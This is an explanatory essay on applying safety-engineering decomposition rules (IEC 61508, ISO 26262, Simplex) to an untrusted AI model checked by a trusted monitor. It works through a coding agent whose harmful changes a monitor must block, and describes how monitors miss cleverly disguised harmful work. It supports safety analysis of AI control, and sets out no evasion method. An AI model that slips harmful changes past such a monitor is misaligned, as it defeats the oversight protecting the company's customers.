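# Splitting a high assurance requirement between an untrusted AI model and a trusted monitor

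## What is being split, and between which components?

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that covers equipment that must act correctly at the right moment to prevent harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's general standard, IEC 61508, and its short guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) uses an electric motor as an example. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is part of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not part of functional safety, because it does not have to act.

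When a safety requirement is so strict that building a single component to meet it is very hard or very expensive, engineers may, under certain conditions, cover it with two independent components that each meet a weaker requirement. They call this decomposition. An AI developer who wants to use a very capable model, but cannot show that it will behave well, might similarly have a weaker, more trustworthy model check its work, and hope that the two together meet a standard neither could meet alone.

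### Safety requirements and integrity levels

A safety requirement limits the harm a system may do, and a system can fulfil its purpose without meeting it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) contrasts a safety requirement with an ordinary system requirement for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car shall get into the correct lane for its next turn. The safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone driving at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

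IEC divides a safety requirement into two parts, which it illustrates with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis determines what must happen. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The risk assessment determines how certain this must be, based on whether a failure would bruise the operator or take off a hand, and whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In the example, the required level is safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2).

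IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, and ties each to a band of failure rates. (Carmakers have a separate scale, ASIL A to D, in ISO 26262.) The bands below come from *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on the reliability of safety-critical systems.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
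|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is an occasion when the system must behave safely. For a fire pump, each fire is a demand, and a pump that fails to start in 2 out of 100 fires falls in the SIL 1 band. The per-demand column applies only where demands come at most once a year. A safety function that is needed more often, or that works continuously, must meet the hourly figures.

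### Random hardware failures and systematic faults

For hardware, an engineer can check a figure like this with arithmetic. Parts corrode and burn out unpredictably, but across a large stock the failures come at a fairly steady rate, and the rates of several parts combine into a rate for the whole. In its standard for the process industries, IEC (2003) calls these random hardware failures and separates them from systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, design or software. Replacing a part with an identical copy doesn't remove a systematic fault, so someone has to change the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate the equipment. IEC also holds that systematic failures can't be given a statistical rate, because the events that lead to them are too hard to predict.

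Redmill (2000) points out in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Testing cannot supply the missing failure rate at the strict end of the scale either, because even the most lenient SIL 4 target in the hourly column is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,000 years.

So for software, the level determines how rigorous development must be. SIL 1 means sound basic practice: a quality system, documented decisions, thorough testing and review, and independent assessment. Each higher level adds rigour. According to *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020), IEC 61508 deliberately leaves out probabilities of systematic failure. Software instead has a "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of its suitability to implement a safety function at a given SIL.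 The draft third edition of the standard's software part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, still grades its techniques this way, and its scope now mentions classes of AI software. Guidance for aircraft software also intentionally avoids failure probabilities and relies on the rigour of the development process, as Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*.

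Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, sees no technical basis for linking the techniques that IEC 61508 recommends at each SIL to the failure rate that the level implies. One of Bishop's examples is a real system of 200,000 lines of code, developed under a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers found 25 dangerous faults before operational testing began, and one or two probably remained. Bishop then applies a worst-case bound. If N faults remain, and the developers fix each one as soon as it causes a failure, the failure rate after T hours of testing is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With 1,060 hours of testing, this supports a claim of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system went on to run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which suggests that the bound was cautious,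 but 3,000 hours is still far short of the SIL 1 requirement.

Civil aviation has a more encouraging record. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, although the methods are mostly code review, static analysis (examining a program without running it) and testing. The paper attributes the accidents to flawed requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, nobody had addressed the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. Rigour therefore seems to work, even if nobody can derive a number from it. But it works where engineers can understand how the implementation behaves in every circumstance, which they can seldom do with a trained model.

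### Why a trained model's failures are all systematic

A neural network that has finished training is a fixed function. As Pai explains, an input that produces a wrong answer today will produce the same wrong answer whenever it turns up again. Chance comes in only through which inputs arrive. That still allows a failure probability, of a kind:

Pr(failure) = Σₓ 1[the answer to x is wrong] × Pr(x)

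The bracket is 1 for every input x that the model gets wrong and 0 for every input it gets right. The sum weights each value by how often that input occurs, so it equals the share of occasions on which the model fails. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) equates this sum with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

A model's failure rate depends on its workload as well as on the model itself. Suppose a coding model mishandles every database migration of a certain type and gets everything else right. If such migrations make up one task in 1,000, the model fails once in 1,000 tasks. The same model would fail on most tasks if it were used by a team that mostly does these migrations.

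Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed one time and fail the next. This still fits the definition of a systematic fault and is unlike wear, because the trained model fixes the odds of a bad answer to each request, a fresh copy has the same odds, and only a change to the model or to the way people use it will shift them. The computer running the model can break down at random like any other. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) makes a similar distinction. It classes a connection in the network that changes at random during operation as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network, and places faults specific to machine learning in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training data.

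Specialists disagree about how useful the failure probability is. Pai expects aviation regulators to require numerical targets for machine-learnt components, in addition to process rigour, and works out how to derive them. Khlaaf objects to carrying over methods that assume random failures, since they do little to uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the probability is meaningful for a known stream of inputs but is a poor guide to failures on any other stream and doesn't explain why the model fails.

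### The untrusted model and the trusted monitor

The AI pair consists of an untrusted model and a trusted monitor. The untrusted model does the work. It may behave very well, but its developers cannot show that it does. The trusted monitor, which is usually less capable, reviews the actions that the untrusted model proposes and can block them. "Trusted" here means only that people have grounds to believe the monitor will not deliberately cause harm. It may still overlook a great deal, particularly when the work is cleverer than anything the monitor could produce.

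The main reason for this arrangement is that the capable model cannot be assured. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, as long as nobody understands in detail how a machine-learnt component works, its assurance has to rest on black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which give very low confidence. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports that the railway industry's software standard, EN 50128, does not recommend AI for anything above SIL 0, which is below the lowest level in the table. A smaller or simpler model might justify more confidence, but it could not do the job.

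A monitor can avoid this problem when checking work is easier than producing it. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "guard", a highly assured component that checks the main one while it runs. Their example is a nuclear reactor, where a protection system can use a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity to determine whether the core is in a safe state, without a detailed model of its internal processes. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists a similar pattern, in which a supervisor function with fixed limits restricts a machine-learnt component to a safe subset of its possible actions.

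It is unclear how closely reviewing code resembles reading a pressure gauge. A reactor-type guard is simple, and engineers can assure it to a high standard, but a trusted monitor that has to judge whether a software change is harmful will often be a language model itself, with its own systematic faults.

### A coding agent and its monitor

Take a coding agent, an AI system that writes changes to software and applies them, and give it access to the production software that a company's customers are using. Every change is an opportunity to do harm, by deleting records, say, or opening a security hole. The company decides that at most 1 harmful change per 100,000 opportunities may get through. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent produces a harmful change once in 1,000 opportunities, and that the monitor has a miss rate of 1 in 100, meaning that it lets through one in every hundred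 of the harmful changes. (Its coverage, the share it stops, is 99 in 100.) Then:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Over a million opportunities, the agent produces 1,000 harmful changes. The monitor stops 990 of them and 10 get through, which is the most the company allows. If the monitor missed 2 in 100 instead of 1, 20 harmful changes would reach customers, twice the limit.

On the per-demand scale, 1 in 100 is the strict edge of SIL 1, 1 in 1,000 is the strict edge of SIL 2, and 1 in 100,000 is the strict edge of SIL 4, so two modest figures seem to have produced an extreme one. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because a coding agent is used frequently, while a fire pump can wait years for a fire. At 100 changes an hour, the company's target would allow a harmful change every 1,000 hours, which is 100 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1 in the hourly column.

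The split would also greatly reduce the testing needed. To establish a rate of 1 in 100,000 directly, with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300,000 representative changes in a row with no harmful one getting through. To establish the two separate rates with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 changes in a row from the agent with none harmful, and about 300 harmful changes in a row that the monitor catches. That is around a hundredth of the testing, but the saving depends entirely on being able to multiply the two rates.

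Redmill does a similar multiplication for a piece of industrial plant and its protection system, but requires "a very strong argument" that the dangerous failures of the two are independent. For the coding agent, the difficulty is that both figures are averages over inputs. The product is right only if the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the harmful changes that this agent makes. A company that measured its monitor on other harmful changes does not yet know whether this is true.

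## What do functional safety standards allow?

ISO 26262, the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508, has rules for splitting a safety requirement between two components. It calls each component an "element", which can be a whole system, a piece of hardware or a piece of software. IEC 61508 has a similar rule but gives less credit for the split. Neither standard multiplies the two components' failure rates, although people often explain the rules that way.

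### The splits in ISO 26262

*Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, describes how designers assign automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs). They rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how likely the car is to be in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could still avoid it. Together, these ratings determine the hazard's level, from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The designers then write a top-level requirement against the hazard, called a safety goal. The goal takes the hazard's level, and so does everything they derive from the goal. If the goal is ASIL D, every sensor, processor and program that could violate it has to meet ASIL D.

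Decomposition is a way around this inheritance. The rules are in Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), and the chipmaker Microchip gives the full list of permitted splits in its guidance on safety levels:

| Original level | Unequal split | Equal split | Full level plus QM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D) | B(D) + B(D) | D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C) | none | C(C) + QM(C) |
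| ASIL B | none | A(B) + A(B) | B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | none | none | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter outside the brackets is the level to which engineers must develop the element. The letter inside is the level of the original safety goal, included because decomposition does not lower the level for all of the work. According to the vocabulary in the second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the reviews, audits and assessments that confirm functional safety stay at the level of the safety goal. So engineers may write a B(D) program with the methods for ASIL B, but its reviewers must still treat it as part of an ASIL D case.

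QM stands for quality management, and by itself it marks an element with no safety requirement. An element marked QM(D) does have a safety requirement, but the company's ordinary quality management can be enough for developing that element.

Azevedo and colleagues summarise the table by assigning 0 to QM, 1 to ASIL A, 2 to B, 3 to C and 4 to D. When a requirement is split in two, the numbers for the two parts must add up to at least the original number. Azevedo and colleagues also use illustrative costs of 10 for an ASIL A element, 20 for B, 40 for C and 50 for D, because anecdotal evidence suggests that the biggest jump in cost is between B and C. With these figures, two ASIL B elements cost 40 in total, compared with 50 for a single ASIL D element.

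Engineers can split a requirement more than once. In ISO's example, an ASIL D requirement is split into C(D) and A(D), and the C(D) requirement is then split into B(D) and A(D). This leaves three elements at B, A and A, and the letter in brackets stays D throughout.

ISO requires the two elements to be redundant, meaning that each must satisfy the initial requirement by itself. However one element fails, the other must still prevent the hazard. If switching an element off would not prevent the hazard, as with steering, engineers must also show that the remaining element will be available when the car needs it. A component that selects between two channels generally keeps the original level, since its failure could defeat both.

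Engineers have to apply these rules to one safety requirement at a time. Suppose a hazard rated D arises only if components Y and Z both fail, but a failure of Z alone causes another hazard, rated B. For the first hazard alone, Z could be rated QM as long as Y is rated D. But because of the second hazard, Z must be rated at least B.

### The single step in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grades an element's defences against systematic faults by its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) explains that if several sufficiently independent elements back each other up, the combination counts as one grade better than the weakest element. Two SC 2 elements together count as SC 3, and so do three, because a combination can gain only one grade however many elements it contains. Engineers also can't combine two SC 1 pairs, each counting as SC 2, to reach SC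 3, because Microchip notes that an element may be used in this way only once.

This makes IEC 61508 much stricter than ISO 26262 about combining elements. Under ISO 26262, engineers could split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B and then split each of those into two at ASIL A, so four independent ASIL A elements could in principle meet an ASIL D requirement. Under IEC 61508, four SC 1 elements never count as more than SC 2. Adding a weaker element to a stronger one also helps less under IEC 61508. In ISO 26262, an ASIL C element and an ASIL A element can together meet an ASIL D requirement, whereas in Reeve's example an SC 1 element combined with an SC 2 element reaches only SC 2, the grade the better element already had.

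Systematic capability is only one limit on what engineers may claim. In another of Reeve's examples, the hardware arrangement of three redundant elements would support SIL 4, but their lowest systematic capability is SC 2, so the group counts as SIL 3. The designer must then calculate the probability of random hardware failures and show that it also meets the target.

Some engineers think that even one step is too much. Ricque (2013), in *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, objects to the version of the rule in IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries. A SIL 3 function usually needs a second device to survive a hardware breakdown. The usual design has two SC 3 devices, but under the rule two SC 2 devices are enough. The designer gets credit against systematic faults for a device that was required anyway, and Ricque asks why anyone would then buy SC 3 equipment.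 Ricque's suggestions include requiring the two devices to be diverse.

The objection is strongest for two identical devices, which share every design fault. IEC 61508 provides some protection against this. Reeve notes that engineers must justify the independence of the elements with an analysis of common causes of failure, which must be more thorough at higher SILs.

### What counts as sufficient independence

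ISO 26262 requires a similar analysis, called dependent failure analysis. Two failures are dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. According to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, the analysis identifies single events or causes that could invalidate the independence of the elements and violate a safety requirement.

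Dependent failures come in two forms. In a common cause failure, one event or root cause makes both elements fail, as when a voltage surge destroys two processors on the same power supply. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail, as when a faulty program overwrites the memory that another program is using. The first edition of the standard treated the two as mutually exclusive. In the second edition, they can overlap, because a cascading failure can be the root cause of a common cause failure.

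Similar failures are especially dangerous when engineers rely on comparing two components. ISO gives the example of a system that switches to a safe state if the readings from its two temperature sensors differ by 5°C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction and their readings stay less than 5°C apart, the system does not detect the fault. ISO calls this a common mode failure. How similar the failures must be to escape detection depends on the comparison. If a circuit compares two processors at every clock cycle, their failures go undetected only if they are exactly the same.

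Decomposition requires independence between the elements, which people often confuse with a weaker condition called freedom from interference. The safety consultancy exida explains that freedom from interference means only that no cascading failure between the elements leads to a violation of a safety goal. Independence also requires that no common cause failure leads to one. For example, two programs on one computer may be free from interference if neither can touch the other's memory or use up its processor time, but they aren't independent if a fault in the computer's clock could make both fail dangerously.

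Microchip lists ways to make two hardware elements independent under IEC 61508. The elements can use different methods to get the same result, or different types of equipment. They should not share parts or services, such as power supplies, whose failure would be dangerous for both, and they should not share operating, maintenance or test procedures. For random hardware faults, engineers can also estimate the beta factor, which is the share of failures that will affect both elements.

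Under ISO 26262, using two copies of the same program is generally not enough to split a safety requirement, since both copies contain the same bugs. The standard makes an exception where the analysis gives evidence of independence, or shows that the possible common causes of failure lead to a safe state. Engineers who split a requirement between two programs must check independence at the level of the whole system, because the programs may share a processor or an operating system.

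For automated driving, dependent failure analysis may have to cover more than malfunctions. ISO 26262 does not deal with the normal performance of a system, so a camera that works as designed but can't see through fog falls outside it. If the second sensor can't see through fog either, fog is a common cause of failure even though neither sensor is faulty. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) proposes ways of extending the analysis to such technological shortcomings.

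Engineers who want the lower levels must show that the two elements are sufficiently independent. If they cannot, both requirements and both elements take the original level. They may still keep the second element, but with the costs that Azevedo and colleagues use, a pair planned at ASIL B and B for a cost of 40 would become a pair at D and D for a cost of 100, twice the cost of one ASIL D element. No Magic's modelling software for engineers automates the easy part, filling in the level of one requirement when the user sets the level of the other. The user still has to write a separate requirement for independence and link it to the split.

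### A motor that must not start at speed

Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, describe an industrial example in which a processor switches on a car's electric motor in response to several sensors. The safety goal, rated ASIL D in the hazard analysis, is to avoid switching the motor on when the sensor readings do not warrant it. The motor is safe when it is off. Each sensor measures something different, and a fault in any one could wrongly start the motor, so every sensor inherits ASIL D, as do the processor and its software.

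The engineers first look for parts that cannot violate the goal. The motor is a brushless three-phase type, which turns only if it receives three precisely timed signals. A broken driver circuit (the electronics that feed current to the motor) could not produce these signals by accident, so the driver and the motor can drop to QM. This reduction requires no decomposition, but it would not be available with another type of motor.

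Next, the engineers go back to the hazard analysis and find that unwanted activation is dangerous only above a certain speed. They add a speed sensor and a rule that the motor must not run above that speed, so harm requires two failures. Even with this mechanism, everything that could violate the safety goal stays at ASIL D until the engineers show that the mechanism is independent.

The engineers consider running the speed check as a program on the existing processor, with the application software at QM and the check at ASIL D. The two programs would share an operating system, memory and the processor's arithmetic unit, and the engineers would have to rule out dangerous failures through each. They decide this raises too many issues and move the check to separate hardware, a programmable gate array with its own clock and power supply. The array contains no software and costs about a tenth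 as much as a full processor. When the car exceeds the speed threshold, the array disables the motor's driver circuit.

Each requirement is now enough by itself. No unwanted activation occurs if the processor never sends a wrong command, and if it does send one at high speed, the gate array keeps the motor off. The engineers can develop the array to ASIL D(D) and leave the complicated application software at QM(D).

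Favaro and Piovesan also consider the other two splits. B(D) + B(D) would need two roughly equal processors running deliberately different software, which they call prohibitively expensive. C(D) + A(D) would put the processor at C and the safety element at A, because the safety element in this project could be an older part that the company had to reuse, and it might be too simple for a more demanding role. The reverse would be more intuitive, and ISO recommends giving the safety mechanism the higher level because such mechanisms are usually smaller and simpler than what they protect.

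### Splitting the car instead of the requirement

Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, argue that "requirements decomposition" would be a better name, because "ASIL decomposition" suggests that an ASIL is a quantity engineers can divide among parts. *Article #299* (sakurai, 2020) quotes a passage in which they say people often ask them how to decompose an ASIL D safety goal into ASIL B elements. People who ask this start from the result they want. Engineers can't build an ASIL D element from ASIL B elements without first considering whether the architecture provides redundant requirements and independent elements to carry them. Sakurai adds that the question is just as typical in Japan.

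The paper illustrates the mistake with a car that steers all four wheels electronically. sakurai (2020), in *Article #302*, reproduces the set-up: a sensor reads the steering wheel, and an electronic control unit (ECU) sends commands to one actuator on the front axle and another on the rear. One ASIL D requirement is that a failure of the wheel actuation must not leave the car without directional control. An engineer then splits it like this:

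- The front actuation shall provide directional control according to the ECU's commands. ASIL C(D).
- The rear actuation shall provide directional control according to the ECU's commands. ASIL A(D).

The split is not valid, even though C and A are a permitted pair for D. The engineer has divided the steering system into its physical parts and given each part a share of the level. *Article #303* (Sakurai, 2020) explains that if the front wheels jam at full left, the rear wheels can hardly keep the car on the road. Neither requirement satisfies the original by itself, so they are not redundant. The two axles also take their commands from the same ECU, and one fault there could misdirect both. A valid split would need something like two separate controller-and-actuator pairs, either of which could steer the car safely even if the other had jammed.

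Ward and Crozier then consider the requirement that a failure in the steering-wheel sensing must not give the ECU an incorrect value for the driver's intended direction. This requirement suits decomposition better because three redundant sensors read the same steering wheel and can back each other up in a way that a front and a rear axle cannot. Ward and Crozier split the requirement in two stages.

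### Why the levels do not multiply

A second misuse is to treat the levels as probabilities. Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, a web page that applies the automotive rules to AI, explains the split of ASIL D into B and B with the equation 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴. It then applies the same arithmetic to a critical AI decision that must fail less than once in 100 million times. It claims that a machine-learning component and a rule-based check, each "ASIL B equivalent", can achieve this together.

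The equation does not fit the page's own table, which gives ASIL B a target failure rate of 10⁻⁷, because the square of 10⁻⁷ is 10⁻¹⁴. The 10⁻⁴ seems to come from working backwards from ASIL D's 10⁻⁸. Adding levels resembles adding logarithms, so if the numbers from 0 to 4 are a logarithmic scale, each level is a factor of 100. That makes B 10⁻⁴, but it also makes A 10⁻², and the table gives A as 10⁻⁶. The page also allows ASIL C to be split into two elements at ASIL A, which the standard does not allow.

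An ASIL for software, like a SIL, sets how rigorous development must be. It is not a failure probability, so no choice of numbers would make the equation valid. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that ISO 26262 sets no precise figures for acceptable probabilities of failure, and a presentation from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center describes the separation of hazard level from failure rate as one of the standard's strengths.

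The table of permitted splits is a convention about how much rigour is enough. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, a paper from 2009, two years before the first edition of ISO 26262, argued that standards had presented such schemes without justification. The rule in IEC 61508 doesn't follow from multiplying failure probabilities either. Two independent elements in the SIL 2 band (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per demand) would fail together between once in a million and once in 10,000 demands. That is SIL 4 or better, but the rule gives the pair only SC 3.

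Even for hardware, where failure rates do exist, the equation has the wrong units. The blogger sakurai makes this point in *Article #303* about a common diagram that squares a failure rate. The targets in ISO 26262 are rates per hour, and a rate per hour times a rate per hour gives a figure per hour squared, which is not a failure rate. The missing factor is time. If two components have small failure rates λ₁ and λ₂, and nobody repairs them during a lifetime of T hours, each fails at some point with probability of about λT. Both fail with probability λ₁λ₂T², and dividing by T gives the average hourly rate:

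rate of double failure ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × T

The difference can be very large. Take two components that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, in a car that runs for 10,000 hours. Each has a 63% chance of failing in that time, so the chance that both fail is about 40%. These figures are exact because the approximation above is too rough at rates this high. Averaged over the car's life, that is one double failure in about 25,000 hours, whereas the equation gives one in 100 million. The equation would hold only if someone checked both components every hour and repaired any that had failed.

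Engineers can multiply failure probabilities when analysing random hardware failures, if they have shown that the channels fail independently and have taken account of time. But ISO states that decomposition leaves the requirements on random hardware failures unchanged, and Favaro and Piovesan list the opposite belief among their top ten misconceptions. In the motor example, the application software can drop to QM(D), but engineers must still show that the hardware meets the ASIL D targets.

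The Delegation Risk Framework page also gives a worked example in which a car's emergency brakes must not fail to engage when needed. A neural network looks for obstacles with a camera, and a second detector "confirms" them with lidar, which measures distance by laser. If "confirms" means that the brakes engage only when both detectors report an obstacle, a miss by either one prevents braking. The split would then have the same flaw as the one between the front and rear axles, since neither detector could meet the requirement by itself. Letting either detector trigger the brakes would provide redundancy for this requirement, but the car would brake unnecessarily more often.

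The page warns that AI systems may have correlated failures, that their failure rates change with their inputs, and that a checker's coverage is hard to define. It advises developers to assume that independence is imperfect and to add a margin. That is sensible, but the margin is hard to size when the figures it is meant to correct do not come from measurements.

Multiplying the figures for the coding agent and its monitor, 1/1,000 × 1/100, avoids the problem with units because both are shares of cases, not hourly rates. The company still could not cite ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 to support the result. Those standards would allow it to develop one or both components less rigorously once it had shown that they were independent, but they would not give it a failure rate for the pair.

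## Which permitted split fits an untrusted model with a trusted monitor?

Suppose the company with the coding agent treats its limit on harmful changes like an ASIL D requirement. ISO 26262 applies only to road vehicles, so this is an analogy, but it helps specify what the company would have to show about each component. Two of the permitted splits are candidates. In the symmetric split, B(D) + B(D), the model and the monitor each have to meet a middling standard. In the asymmetric split, D(D) + QM(D), the monitor has to meet the full standard, while ordinary quality management is enough for the model. An untrusted model does not qualify for the symmetric split, which would otherwise be more attractive because neither component has to meet the full standard.

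### The symmetric split needs a model with a grade

ISO 26262 accepts two ASIL B elements in place of one ASIL D element because engineers have developed both with the methods for ASIL B. Nobody has developed the untrusted model with those methods, so it counts as 0 on the scale that Azevedo and colleagues use. An ASIL B monitor counts as 2, so the pair totals 2, which is enough only for an ASIL B requirement.

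*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) suggests pairing an opaque AI component in an ASIL D function with a monitor at, for example, ASIL B. Under the permitted splits, the AI component would then have to meet ASIL B too.

Yang and Wang's experiment also illustrates the difference between a monitor's grade and its coverage. They wrote a safety rule in formal logic and generated a small monitoring program from it. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They then tested a pedestrian-detection neural network in 100 simulated driving scenarios made difficult by rain, fog, glare or street furniture. The network failed in 31 scenarios without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It missed the other two because the network had labelled a pedestrian as something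 else, such as a statue, and the rule covered only objects that the network had labelled as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian a statue, but a monitor could apply this rule only if it had another way to identify pedestrians.

A program this simple could plausibly earn a high grade, since engineers can check that it applies its rule correctly, but it would still have missed the two pedestrians.

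*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke et al., 2026) applies decomposition inside a single large network. Separate branches process the camera, lidar and other inputs so that the car can still drive acceptably if one sensor degrades, and the paper compares this to redundant subsystems under ISO 26262. But all the branches feed one shared network, and the implementation outlined in the paper even merges the lidar data with the camera image before a single vision network processes them. A fault in the shared part could defeat every branch, and the paper leaves verifying independence to future work.

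Adding more learned components does not make up for the missing grade either. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, consider using three or more, each with a different design, training data and development team. They borrow the idea from hardware, where ISO 26262 generally treats a combination of three or more independent faults as safe because it is so unlikely. However, they know of no way other than decomposition to lower a learned component's level after the hazard analysis, so each of the three might still need safety measures at the original level. They also doubt that engineers can make the error rates of learned components as low as those of hardware parts.

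### The asymmetric split puts the whole requirement on the monitor

For the asymmetric split, the company would write two requirements:

- The model shall not propose a harmful change. QM(D).
- The monitor shall block every harmful change. D(D).

Each requirement would be enough by itself, so they are redundant in the way ISO requires. The arrangement is the same as in the electric motor example, where the complicated application software dropped to QM(D) and a simple gate array took D(D). In the Japanese blog post *ASILデコンポジション (2)* (sakurai, 2018), the ungraded part is a microcontroller's software and the graded part is a hardware circuit that can cut off its output. A reader asked whether it is acceptable that only one of the two elements can detect a failure. sakurai replied that ISO 26262 never requires a redundant architecture, only safety mechanisms where they are necessary, and that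 a monitor can be one.

In the most practicable of Morikawa and Matsubara's five design concepts for machine learning, a monitor checks the learned component's output, or feedback from the machinery it controls, and stops it or substitutes a safe value when something is wrong. Once engineers have analysed and removed common causes of failure and cascading failures between the two, they can treat the learned component as not safety-related. The monitor takes on the SIL or ASIL that the learned component originally had.

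Under this split, nobody has to assure the model, but the model's good record does not reduce what the monitor must achieve. In the coding example, the company allowed 1 harmful change per 100,000 opportunities and relied on the agent to produce only 1 in 1,000, so the monitor could miss 1 harmful change in 100. The standards do not convert levels into figures like these, but if the company gave the agent no credit, it would have to assume that any change might be harmful, and the monitor could miss only 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch about 300,000 harmful changes in a row, compared with about 300 before. Testing the whole system directly would take about the same number of changes, but they could be ordinary ones, which are much easier to collect.

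If the monitor is itself a language model, the company has to assure a language model to the full level. Morikawa and Matsubara list the obstacles to assuring a learned component, and these also apply to one that checks another. Developers can't fully specify what the component should do, so they can't derive a complete set of tests. They can rarely trace a wrong output to its cause or review the component's internal workings exhaustively, and they have to validate the whole system again after any retraining.

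They suggest measuring a learned component's failure rate instead, with a formula from an IEC specification for safety-critical sensors. If L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour, the probability P of a safe output must satisfy:

P > 1 − L/D

SIL 3 allows at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At 100 changes an hour, a SIL 3 monitor could give a dangerous answer at most once in a billion changes, and the company would need about three billion error-free trials to show this with 95% confidence. The asymmetric split therefore suits an untrusted model very well, but only if the monitor is not another model of the same kind.

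### Simplex and its assumptions

Control engineers have long used an architecture called Simplex, which pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can verify with a simple, verifiable backup. If the system approaches an unsafe region, the backup takes over. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Lui Sha, a co-author, and in *Synergistic Simplex* they extend Perception Simplex, a version for self-driving cars.

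In Perception Simplex, a learned layer drives the car, and a safety layer looks for obstacles with lidar and a conventional algorithm. Engineers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings, so the minimum height increases with distance. They use this guarantee to work out a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned layer misses a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop. This is safe, but it can make the car drive much more cautiously than necessary.

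Synergistic Simplex reduces this cost by giving the learned layer a second chance. When the safety layer rejects an action, it returns the constraints that the action violated, and the learned layer proposes another. If the new action also fails the check, the safety layer substitutes its own. Bansal and colleagues prove that the resulting action is always safe, given three assumptions about the safety layer:

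- If the check approves an action, the action really is safe.
- The system starts in a state where a verified safe action exists, and taking that action always leads to another such state.
- The safety layer operates only under conditions for which its guarantees hold.

The system can take the learned layer's original action, its revised action or the safety layer's own action. It takes either of the learned layer's actions only after the check has approved it, and the safety layer's action is safe by assumption. The proof requires nothing of the learned layer and holds even if every action that layer proposes is dangerous, which is why Simplex is a good model for the asymmetric split.

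A language model that reviews code would not satisfy the first assumption, which allows the check to reject safe actions but never to approve a dangerous one. Even a miss rate of 1 in 100 breaks the proof. The second assumption is more promising, because a company can usually block a change and leave its software as it was. But refusing a change is not always safe. If the agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping may leave the records unusable, and refusing an urgent security fix leaves the software vulnerable. The third assumption would require the company to specify in advance which kinds of change its monitor can judge, and to stop the agent from making any others.

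Bansal and colleagues note that safety certification standards prohibit the safety layer from using information from unverifiable machine learning, and they try to relax this rule for particular outputs. In their example, the safety layer uses the learned layer's lane detection, which is independent of obstacle detection only in the sense that no information flows between them. The two functions can still read the same sensors, so this is closer to freedom from interference than to the independence that ISO requires for decomposition. Using the lane detection output is also a much smaller concession than letting a learned component make the safety decision, as a language-model monitor would.

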